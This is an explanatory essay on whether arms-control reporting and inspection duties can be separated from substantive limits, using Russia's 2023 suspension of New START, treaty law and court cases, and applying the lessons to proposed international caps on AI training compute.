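# Can verification and reporting be separated from limits in arms control and AI agreements?

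## What do limits, reports and inspections each do in an agreement?

In arms control agreements, states accept limits on the weapons they hold, build or test. Since the late 1980s, the main agreements between Washington and Moscow have mostly also required each side to report information about those weapons and let the other side's inspectors check it. In 2023 Russia tried to keep the limits without the reporting and inspections under New START, a treaty the two countries signed in 2010 to cap their long-range nuclear forces and which expired in February 2026. On 21 February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced a suspension, meaning that Russia would stop performing its treaty duties for a time without leaving the treaty, but promised that Russia would "continue to strictly comply with the quantitative restrictions". By March Russia had stopped sending the notifications that the treaty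 required, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Its failure to allow inspections dated back to 2022, according to the US State Department's annual report on the treaty (2025).

Separability is the question of whether a limit can continue after the duties that let others check it have lapsed. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence also raise this question, because many of them would cap the computing power used to train an AI model and require states to report it. No such treaty exists yet, so the basic terms are easiest to learn from nuclear treaties, which have decades of practice behind them.

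### How the parts work together

A substantive limit is the restraint an agreement exists to secure. Article II of New START set three: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). A reporting obligation is a duty to hand over information. It may be a declaration (a full list at the start), a periodic data exchange that renews the list, or a notification that something on the list has changed or is about to. An inspection is a visit by the other party's officials to count or measure. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, which does not require the other side to grant access. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) describes them as satellites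 and other remote sensing.

Verification is the whole process of judging, from evidence such as reports and inspections, whether a party complies. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) separates collecting data from the final judgement, which it treats as more political than technical because leaders must decide whether an ambiguous finding matters.

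New START shows how reports and inspections work together. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it arrived at its destination. The United States then knew when to look for the missile by satellite. The missile had a unique identifier, and a shared database recorded the numbers, types and locations of the weapons under the treaty, including how many warheads were on each deployed missile. Up to ten times a year, American inspectors could visit a missile, submarine or air base at short notice, choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. Inspectors could also make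 up to eight visits a year to sites with only non-deployed weapons. Russia had the same rights in the United States.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the regular exchange of data as the foundation of the verification system, with the other measures checking that data selectively. An inspector who counts four warheads on a missile learns very little unless the other side has already declared a number for that missile. If it has, the count either confirms the declaration or shows that it is false.

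Inspections only sample the list, so they are far more likely to catch large deceptions than small ones. Suppose a state loads extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors examine ten missiles a year at random. The chance that they find at least one overloaded missile is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the state cheats on only 2 per cent of its missiles, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, and if it cheats on 30 per cent, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real inspectors do not choose quite at random and some of the ten visits would go to bomber bases. A government can accept missing small violations if they do not change the military balance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American standard has been confidence that the United States would detect "militarily significant violations" in time to respond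 to them.

Sampling has a second weakness, which more visits would not fix. It can test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because a missile left off the list will never come up in the sample. Mayhew and colleagues trace the importance of this distinction to Iraq, whose secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991 although international inspectors had been checking the material it declared. To look for undeclared weapons, a state uses satellites and other intelligence, or challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. New START provided for inspections at listed and formerly declared facilities, while its 1991 predecessor, START, also allowed visits to some "suspect sites". The Congressional Research Service attributes the narrower inspections under New START partly to the fact that, after fifteen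 years of counting Russian missiles under START, the United States worried much less about a hidden stock.

When a party suspends a treaty, declarations, notifications and on-site inspections stop, but satellite monitoring continues. The Congressional Research Service points out that each country would run its satellites with or without an agreement, whereas on-site inspections operate only within one. Satellite monitoring still depends a little on the treaty, though. Article X of New START forbade each party to interfere with the other's monitoring or to use concealment that impeded it, and a state that treats the whole treaty as suspended may consider itself free of that duty too.

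When inspections are suspended, how well outsiders can still check a limit depends on what it counts. The SALT I agreement of 1972 barred construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The two sides relied on national technical means alone to verify it, which made sense because missile silos are large and don't move. Warheads are harder to check this way because they sit under a missile's nose cone. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes the State Department's conclusion that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the limit on deployed warheads. A single treaty can therefore contain some limits that outsiders can still check without inspections and others that they mostly cannot.

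### What an AI agreement would count

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model, while engineers measure hardware speed in FLOP per second. To compare clusters built from different chips, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses half of that, a thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

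Most proposals that set a numerical threshold apply it to total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four name a threshold, all in training FLOP. Earlier proposals in the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) use the same unit.

The reasons for limiting compute rather than capability are largely practical. Governments fear what a model can do, but nobody can yet reliably determine that from its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* favours compute as a point of control because frontier models need a lot of it, it sits in physical machines that others can detect, count and withhold, and few firms make or own the best chips. Algorithms and data have almost none of these properties, since anyone can copy them. Training compute is still only a stand-in for danger, and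 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says just that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year.

Proposals for AI agreements divide the work much as the nuclear treaties do. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, most existing chips come under control when states declare them on joining, and detection is used to find any that remain hidden. The declarations would have to supply much that open-source research has not found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that located facilities holding 15 per cent of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,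 2025) divides the task in much the same way, into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and ruling out undeclared uses.

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't measure the compute used in a training run. That total builds up over weeks inside a data centre that looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of "compute accounting" in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier reruns parts of the declared work to test the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Without the register, the verifier has nothing to test, so on this reasoning a cap on training compute depends more on reporting than a cap on missile launchers does.

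### Three senses of separability

Reporting and inspections are legally separable from a limit if a state may stop reporting and admitting inspectors while it treats the limit as binding. Russia justified its suspension of New START by accusing the United States of a material breach, a violation serious enough under treaty law to release the other side from its duties. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid" and said Russia was still bound by all its duties under the treaty.

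In the practical sense, the questions are whether the limit still holds and whether anyone can tell. The answers can differ, because a state may keep to a cap that nobody can check. Both can also be matters of degree. For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the New START limits, but it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. That is roughly the uncertainty one would expect once inspectors were no longer counting warheads on site.

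Strategically, reports and inspections can benefit one side more than the other. A party that provides them gives up some secrecy, a party that stops receiving them loses some knowledge, and the two sides may value secrecy and knowledge differently. A state with good satellites and a rival that discloses a lot can do without reports more easily than a state with neither. In its statement of February 2023, Russia treated access as an asset, complaining that American sanctions had hampered its inspectors and so created "obvious unilateral advantages for the United States". In 2009, when the earlier START treaty was about to lapse, Senator Jon Kyl had said that both countries would lose information about each other's forces.

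Inspections and reports may be separable from limits in one sense but not in another. SALT I had no inspections or data exchange, which was lawful because the parties had agreed to none, and each side could still check the limit. A state might also have the legal right to suspend inspections, but find that its rival, unable to see what it is doing, assumes the worst and builds more weapons.

### Five ways to build an agreement

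When reporting stops, the damage to an agreement depends partly on where its drafters put the duty to report. The last row of the table gives a provision from a draft AI treaty, and the other examples are agreements that states have made.

| How the agreement is built | Example | Effect if reporting stops |
|---|---|---|
| Limit and verification in one treaty | New START (2010) | Breach of the treaty that holds the cap |
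| Verification in a separate instrument | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with safeguards agreements | Breach of the separate agreement first |
| Limit alone | Moscow Treaty (2002) | None, as there were no reports |
| Reporting alone | 1988 missile-launch notification agreement | Nothing of substance remains |
| Activity banned unless declared | Draft ban on unmonitored AI chip clusters | Breach of the limit itself |

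The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons, only partly separates limits from verification. Each state's detailed duties to declare nuclear material and admit inspectors are in a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the treaty requires those states to conclude such agreements, so a state that abandons its safeguards agreement also has a compliance problem under the treaty.

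The Moscow Treaty of 2002, formally the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, shows that a limit on its own may constrain little. It set a ceiling of 2,200 deployed strategic warheads for each side but contained no verification provisions. The Bush administration argued that the existing START inspections would be enough. The Congressional Research Service disagrees, because the treaty never defined which warheads counted, so each side declared whatever number it chose and neither could confirm the other's figure. The ceiling was due to apply on only one day, 31 December 2012, but never did because New START replaced the treaty in February 2011.

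In at least one case, reporting without a limit has proved more durable than reporting tied to one. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches because that duty came from a separate 1988 agreement.

If an agreement makes declaration a condition of lawfulness, failing to declare something is itself a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. On the same rough assumptions as before, 16 such chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip rule is far stricter than the training cap it protects. Its advantage is that an inspector who finds a hidden cluster of a hundred chips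 does not have to work out what they were computing, because their presence there is the violation. New START had a modest version of this rule. It did not cap the number of missiles in storage, but it allowed them only at certain kinds of site, apart from short periods of transit, so a missile anywhere else broke the treaty regardless of the totals.

Under the other designs, when a state refuses to report, its partners must decide what the refusal means. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to deal with this. An agreement can define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, or the parties can presume that it indicates a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A ban on undeclared activity makes that presumption unnecessary, but it doesn't help find a cluster that nobody has declared. It also has a drawback when a state refuses openly, because a government that publicly stopped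 reporting its data centres would put every large one it owned in breach on the same day, even if none of them had ever trained a forbidden model.

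## Does treaty law let a state suspend verification and keep the limits?

A state may lawfully suspend verification while the limits stay binding if the other parties agree, or if another party has broken the treaty seriously enough. The law of state responsibility also allows temporary countermeasures, which the United States used in 2023. Russia's suspension of New START probably met none of these conditions.

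The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties, contains the rules on suspension. It had 118 parties in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The parties include Russia, China and Britain, but not France or India. The United States signed in 1970 but has never ratified, according to Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023), so the Convention did not apply as a treaty between Washington and Moscow. Many of its rules still bind non-parties as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they regard it as obligatory. In the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case of 1997, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice treated the rules on material breach and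 changed circumstances as largely customary. The Court has said much less about Article 44, the rule on suspending only part of a treaty.

### Suspending part of a treaty

Under Article 44, a state cannot by default suspend only part of a treaty. If a treaty gives its parties a right to suspend it, they can use that right only to suspend the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or they agree otherwise. A state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds for suspension can usually suspend particular clauses only if the ground concerns those clauses alone. The clauses must also be separable from the rest of the treaty in their application, the other party's acceptance of them must not have been an essential basis of its consent to the treaty, and continuing to perform the rest must not be unjust.

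The New START text in "The World and Japan" Database ties the treaty's caps to its notification rules. Under Article III, a missile or launcher leaves the count only through the procedures in Parts Three and Four of the treaty's Protocol, and Part Four contains the rules on notifications. A state that stops notifying can still count its own warheads without inspections and stay below 1,550, but it no longer has an agreed way to remove an old launcher from the count.

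The condition about consent is harder to meet. It concerns the other party, so if Russia suspends inspections, the test is whether the United States would have accepted the treaty without them, and it almost certainly would not have. The preamble lists a mechanism for verifying compliance as one of the treaty's aims, and Article XIV makes the Protocol, which contains the detailed inspection rules, an integral part of the treaty. When it approved ratification, the US Senate also required the executive to determine whether any Russian noncompliance threatened national security (Parsie 2024, *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*). It is less clear whether the condition about injustice is met. If inspections stop on both sides, the caps still formally bind both equally, though one government may lose more knowledge than the other.

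The parties can avoid all these tests by agreement. Article 57 allows suspension where the treaty provides for it, or at any time if every party consents. (Article 58 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty suspend it among themselves, provided that they do not harm the others' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. It has no bearing on a treaty between two states.)

New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but none of the treaty's sixteen articles provided for suspension. The Protocol let a party temporarily exempt sites from inspection, and in August 2022 Russia used this provision to exempt all its sites. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, told RFE/RL that the provision was for cases such as a flood or an accident. The State Department similarly argued that Russia had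 to name specific conditions at specific facilities and had named none, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*.

The United States and Russia had already shown that they could suspend inspections by consent and keep the limits in force. They agreed to halt inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the halt lasted more than two years, until the United States declined to renew it in June 2022. The American accusation that Russia unlawfully refused inspections concerns only the period after that. The halt was a limited test of keeping limits without verification, because data exchanges and notifications continued throughout.

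### Russia's grounds for suspension

By 2023 Russia had neither American consent nor a suspension clause. Parsie quotes Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated New START for the United States, objecting that the treaty "has no provision for suspension". They are right, but general treaty law allows suspension on some grounds even where a treaty is silent. *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, makes this point in Russia's favour, noting that "suspension" has a meaning in international law although the word does not appear in the treaty. Russia relied on two such grounds, material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances.

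Material breach was the more useful ground for a state that wanted to keep the caps. Under Article 60, a material breach of a bilateral treaty by one party entitles the other to suspend it "in whole or in part", and Article 44's conditions on suspending only part of a treaty do not apply to this ground. If the United States had materially breached New START, Russia could have suspended the inspections alone and left the caps legally in force. A breach is material if it is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

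Russia's most serious allegation was that the United States was over the limit. The United States had reduced its total by converting 56 launch tubes on Trident submarines and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia had complained for years that it could not confirm the conversions. On 1 March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most that the treaty allowed. If the 97 converted items still counted, the true figure was 897, or 12 per cent above the limit. Even one invalid conversion would have put the United States over. The United States answered that it had exhibited the converted items and that Russia could examine them as the treaty provided. Russia's Foreign Ministry said that it had no reliable opportunity to verify the conversions, but it did not claim to have found nuclear weapons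 on the converted systems.

Russia's conduct weakens this argument. Under Article 45, a state can no longer invoke a breach if it knew the facts and then expressly agreed that the treaty should continue. Russia had objected to the conversions since at least 2018, yet in 2021 it agreed to extend New START for five years. Russia could answer that it never dropped the objection and that the alleged breach continued after the extension. But on 8 February 2023, thirteen days before Putin announced the suspension, the Russian Foreign Ministry reaffirmed the country's commitment to the treaty.

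The other alleged breaches explain less of what Russia did. The United States responded to Russia's complaint about sanctions by saying that Russian inspectors had visas and usable air routes. Russia also accused the United States of helping Ukraine attack bases covered by the treaty. If true, that might be a reason to keep American inspectors away from those bases during the war, but it is a much weaker reason to stop sending notifications about every other site.

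A change of circumstances is harder to argue. Article 62 requires a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Russia's Foreign Ministry pointed to the preamble, which speaks of mutual trust and "indivisible security", and argued that the parties would not have signed without those principles. It also said that the United States now sought Russia's "strategic defeat". According to Parsie's summary, Gottemoeller and Brown reply that American aid to Ukraine affected neither the basis nor the extent of the obligations. They are surely right about the extent, because in 2023 Russia had to count the same kinds of weapon and receive the same number of inspections as in 2011.

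In the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case, Hungary argued that the political upheaval of 1989, the project's falling economic value and new environmental knowledge had undone the basis of its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument and held that changed circumstances could end a treaty only in exceptional cases. Russia faced a further difficulty, because a state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation owed to the other party. Every state owes all others a duty not to commit aggression, so the United States could argue that the hostility Russia complained of resulted from its invasion of Ukraine.

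Even if Russia had satisfied Article 62, it could not have used that ground to suspend verification alone. Article 44 allows this only if the ground relates "solely to particular clauses", and hostility between the two countries bears on the caps as much as on the inspections. Russia announced that it was suspending the whole treaty and separately promised to respect the caps. By its own account, the treaty no longer obliged it to keep to them. The United States held that the whole treaty still bound Russia. Neither government claimed that the treaty still bound Russia to the caps but no longer to verification.

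Russia's promise may not have been legally binding by itself. In the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, because it had intended to commit itself. Russia's statement was also public and specific, and it covered the remaining life of the treaty. But it presented restraint as a "responsible approach" that would preserve predictability, which sounds more like a policy than a legal undertaking.

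A valid suspension would also have released the United States, because Article 72 frees both sides from performing the treaty while a suspension lasts. Both must still avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption, and the Foreign Ministry seems to have had this rule in mind when it urged Washington not to hinder resumption. The rule would have been weaker than a cap, because a state could argue that loading spare warheads onto existing missiles doesn't obstruct resumption if it can remove them later.

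Russia's procedure was also hard to defend. Article 65 requires a state to notify the other party of its claim and, except in cases of special urgency, to wait at least three months before acting. If the other party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. Russia treated the suspension as effective on 28 February, a week after announcing it. It might have replied that Article 65 did not apply to its dealings with a state outside the Convention, but the Court thought in 1997 that these procedures generally reflected custom and rested on a duty of good faith.

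No court has ruled on any of this. Neither the United States nor Russia accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and New START sent disagreements to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that Russia refused to convene. Johnson (2025), in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, agrees with the State Department that the suspension violated the treaty. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post by Caroline Zisette for the Fordham International Law Journal, finds a gap in the law because the Convention does not specify how long a suspension may last or whether it can extend to obligations on which the whole treaty depends. She is right about the gap, but it helps only a state that already has a valid ground for suspending.

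### Withholding data as a countermeasure

Refusing inspections can itself be a material breach. In its commentary on what became Article 60, the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Convention, explained that an ancillary provision may be essential if it was important in persuading a party to join. On that view, Russia's refusal gave the United States grounds to suspend the caps, but doing so would have released Russia from them too. The United States instead chose countermeasures, which an official said allowed it to respond "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves".

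A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it answers another state's breach. The Commission set out the rules in its articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, though courts often treat them as a statement of custom. Article 22 contains the excuse, and Articles 49 to 54 limit it:

- The aim must be to induce the other state to comply, and the measure should as far as possible allow performance to resume later (Article 49).
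- Some duties are out of bounds, including the ban on force, fundamental human rights and any dispute-settlement procedure that applies between the two states (Article 50).
- The measure must be in proportion to the injury (Article 51).
- The injured state must first call for compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights (Article 52).
- It must stop once the other state complies (Article 53).

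Article 54 leaves open what states other than the injured one may do, which matters more for treaties with many parties.

The US State Department had listed four measures by June 2023. The United States withheld its half-yearly data update, stopped sending notifications about the location and status of its weapons, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and declined to provide telemetry, the technical data a missile transmits in flight. The department said the United States had warned Russia in advance, would reverse the measures if Russia complied, and would still respect the caps. The list did not include refusing to attend the joint commission, which would have been hard to reconcile with Article 50.

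The telemetry measure needed no legal excuse. New START required the parties to exchange telemetry only on a number of launches they agreed each year, and they had agreed on none, so the State Department noted that the treaty did not oblige it to provide any. The official explanation of the other measures was somewhat ambiguous. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that they would keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to obey. The Commission's articles allow a state to press for compliance but not to punish, and depriving a violator of benefits could serve either purpose. The standing offer to resume was better evidence of a lawful aim.

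Withholding data is easier to defend than exceeding a cap partly because a state can reverse it. In May 2023 the United States published its total numbers of warheads, missiles and launchers, a small part of the data it had withheld in March. It could have sent the rest at any time. The reversal would be imperfect, because old data cannot replace missed inspections and a gap in the record damages what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of what exists and where. But Article 49 requires reversibility only "as far as possible".

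The United States also responded in kind, withholding its own updates and notifications after Russia stopped sending them. According to the Commission's commentary, a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate when it concerns the same obligation as the original breach, or a closely related one. If the United States had deployed 300 extra warheads, it would have responded to missing information by enlarging its force, without having established that Russia was over the limit. Some of that buildup could be reversed, because crews can unload warheads, but new missiles and submarines take years to build and governments do not readily scrap them. Russia would also have had a reason to exceed the cap in turn.

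In Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The Court accepted that Hungary had broken the treaty, but held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. It also held that the treaty survived even though both sides had breached it. By the same reasoning, New START could remain in force after June 2023 even though neither side was sending the reports the treaty required.

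Russia would have struggled to present its refusal as a countermeasure. It would have had to prove an earlier American breach and offer to negotiate, but it had cancelled the meeting at which the two sides were to discuss inspections. Its condition for returning was also too broad, because the Foreign Ministry said Russia could reverse the suspension if Washington made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation", far more than American compliance with New START.

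### Can a state break the reporting rules but keep the limit?

The International Court of Justice came close to answering this question in Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay), decided in 2010. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission before authorising works that might significantly affect the River Uruguay, and to notify and negotiate with the other country. It separately required both countries to prevent pollution. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank without first informing the commission. When the Court gave judgment, one mill had been operating since 2007.

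Argentina argued that the procedural and substantive duties were so closely linked that a breach of the former was automatically a breach of the latter. The Court accepted that notification helps to prevent pollution, but held that a state must answer for each obligation separately, according to its content. It found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of the duties to protect the river. The Court considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

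Legally, this applies well to arms control. A state that fails to report breaches its duty to report, but the failure does not by itself show that the state has exceeded a cap. The State Department reasoned in much the same way about New START. Parsie lists five provisions that the department found Russia had violated by early 2024, all of which concern inspections, data or meetings. The department assessed that Russia had probably not exceeded the warhead limit in 2023.

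The comparison is much weaker on evidence. Argentina lost its pollution claim even though it could take samples from its own side of the river and the Court had years of measurements from both countries. Uruguay's failure to notify denied Argentina a say before construction but did not stop it from testing the water. When Russia stopped reporting and allowing inspections, the United States lost much of the evidence it could use to judge the number of warheads on each missile.

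The burden of proof therefore has a different effect on a warhead limit. In Pulp Mills the Court required Argentina to prove its claim, while expecting Uruguay to cooperate in providing evidence. Applied strictly to warheads, that rule would benefit the state that concealed the most. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who dissented, were uneasy about separating procedural from substantive duties even for a river. They argued that where substantive duties are vague, compliance with procedure is an important indication of whether a state has met them. A cap of 1,550 warheads is precise, but a state that cannot see the other side's warheads depends just as heavily on procedure to judge compliance.

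In Corfu Channel (1949), Britain sued Albania after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The Court recognised that a state often cannot obtain direct proof of what happens inside another's territory, and allowed it to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. But the inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Russia's silence after February 2023 would not by itself have proved a violation to that standard, because Russia had an open political motive for stopping its reports and would have stopped them whether or not it was exceeding the limit on deployed warheads.

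## What happened to the New START limits after inspections and data exchange stopped?

The United States and Russia seem to have stayed within the limits, or very close to them, until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The main doubt is whether Russia deployed slightly more warheads than the treaty allowed for part of 2024. Since the treaty expired, no agreed limit has covered either country's long-range nuclear forces. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in November 2026 but announced no talks on a new limit.

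American and Russian inspectors made their last visits before the pandemic halt of March 2020, almost six years before the treaty ended, so the gap in inspections was about twice as long as the suspension. Declarations and notifications continued for the first three years of that gap and then stopped, which left the caps without inspections or reports for the rest of it.

### What each side knew while the checks worked

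Each side learned about the other's warheads at three levels of detail, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). Twice a year, it received the other's total and the number at each missile and submarine base. When its inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then counted the warheads on a single missile themselves.

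Between these snapshots, each side notified the other of changes. If a missile went into storage, or a submarine unloaded its missiles for long maintenance, the warheads on those missiles were no longer counted, and the other side learned of this from a notice about the missiles.

By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. The maximum of 18 inspections a year for each side would total 324 over nine years, so both sides must have used nearly every inspection they were allowed. The notifications averaged almost six a day over twelve years. They supplied far more of the routine information than inspections did, although inspections got most of the attention in the later dispute.

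The two sides could also exchange telemetry on an equal number of missile launches, up to five a year. The State Department did not list this exchange among the measures that helped verify the warhead cap, so its loss probably did the least harm to the limits.

The last figures that each side declared show how much room it had under each cap.

| Cap | Limit | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
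|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Russia was one warhead below the limit but could have deployed another 160 missiles and bombers under the 700 cap. The United States had reached the launcher limit but could have added 131 warheads.

### How the checks stopped

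Russia and the United States began discussing how to resume inspections halted by the pandemic in mid-2021 but could not agree on terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia exempted all its sites from inspection in August 2022, a day after the United States gave notice of an inspection. In November, Russia called off the joint commission's meeting in Egypt four days before it was due to start.

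On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. It found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting. It raised a separate concern about the warhead limit, although Russia was still sending data and notifications. Putin announced the suspension three weeks later, and Russia stopped sending notifications on 28 February.

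The United States took countermeasures in two stages. It withheld its half-yearly data on 30 March but kept sending notifications about its missiles until 1 June, so for three months Russia received notifications without sending any. In June the United States also revoked Russian inspectors' visas, though the State Department noted that Russia had not asked to send an inspection team since 25 February 2020.

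The table shows which duties each country dropped and which it kept.

| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the three caps | Promised to, as a political choice | Said that it did, as a legal duty |
| Admit inspectors | Refused from August 2022 | Offered from June 2022, withdrew the offer in June 2023 |
| Send data twice a year | Stopped after the September 2022 figures | Stopped in March 2023, but published its totals that May |
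| Give notice of movements and changes of status | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Meet in the joint commission | Refused from November 2022 | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |
| Exchange telemetry | Would not discuss it | Would not send it unilaterally |
| Give notice of missile launches (1988 agreement) | Said it would continue | Continued |

The United States also kept giving notice of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. Within New START itself, the caps were almost the only obligations that both sides still claimed to observe. In March 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called his country's restraint "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill", according to the Arms Control Association. Putin's conditions for resuming the other obligations were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France be included in arms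 control talks, according to the Association's *New START on the Brink*.

The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, judged that without inspections and data the treaty amounted to good-faith commitments. That fairly describes what the two governments still owed each other in practice, but it omits how much each could learn on its own about the other's compliance, which differed greatly from one limit to another.

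### Why launchers stayed countable and warheads did not

Satellites can photograph silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose. To show the difference in size, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, drew Russian missiles, submarines and bombers to scale beside a single nuclear weapon. If Russia had added one warhead to each of a hundred missiles, the missiles would have looked the same from above, but its total would have risen to 1,649 warheads, about 6 per cent over the limit.

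The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), by American, Russian and German specialists, reached the same conclusion ten months into the suspension. It predicted that both sides would continue to count missiles, launchers and bombers with "fairly high confidence", but would grow less sure over time that the other was observing the warhead limit.

The difference was wider because Russia was far below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers but just below the limit on warheads. To exceed the limit of 700 missiles and bombers, it would have had to deploy 161 more than it declared in September 2022, an increase of almost 30 per cent. Satellite analysts could have miscounted these by dozens and still correctly concluded that Russia was within the limit. For warheads, an error of two would have been enough to make the conclusion wrong, and even perfect photographs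 of every launcher could not have produced a count that precise.

Ordinary operations made the warhead total still harder to follow. If a submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each unloads them for long maintenance, the total falls by 64, then rises by 64 when the submarine returns to service. A government with 1,549 deployed warheads has to time these changes carefully to stay within the limit of 1,550, and could exceed it for a few weeks without planning to build up its forces. The United States could follow such changes as they happened until the notifications stopped, after which it had to infer them.

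The State Department's annual reports to Congress show what this did to its judgements:

- For 2022, when Russia was still sending data but admitting no inspectors, the department thought Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of the year. Any excess in earlier months had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
- As of July 2023 it had seen no significant activity above the caps, but warned that its confidence would "diminish over time" if Russia kept withholding information, as Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* reports.
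- For 2023 as a whole, by Parsie's account, it judged that Russia had probably not exceeded the warhead limit.
- For 2024, the year of the possible small excess, it thought Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the time and could not determine whether it had complied.
- For 2025 it estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps, according to CBS News.

The doubt about warheads therefore began before the suspension. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes the concern in the report for 2022 to incomplete verification, when only the inspections were missing. The United States still had a declared warhead number for each base but could no longer check it. The department noted that inspections also discourage false declarations, because a state that makes them risks being caught. After February 2023, the United States had no new declarations to check.

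The department's finding for 2024 was weaker than its finding for 2023, as it had predicted. But after nearly five years without an inspection and almost two without data, it was still highly confident that Russia had made no large breach, though it could not rule out a small one. This may be because loading hundreds of extra warheads would probably require convoys and weeks of work at several bases, which satellites have a reasonable chance of detecting.

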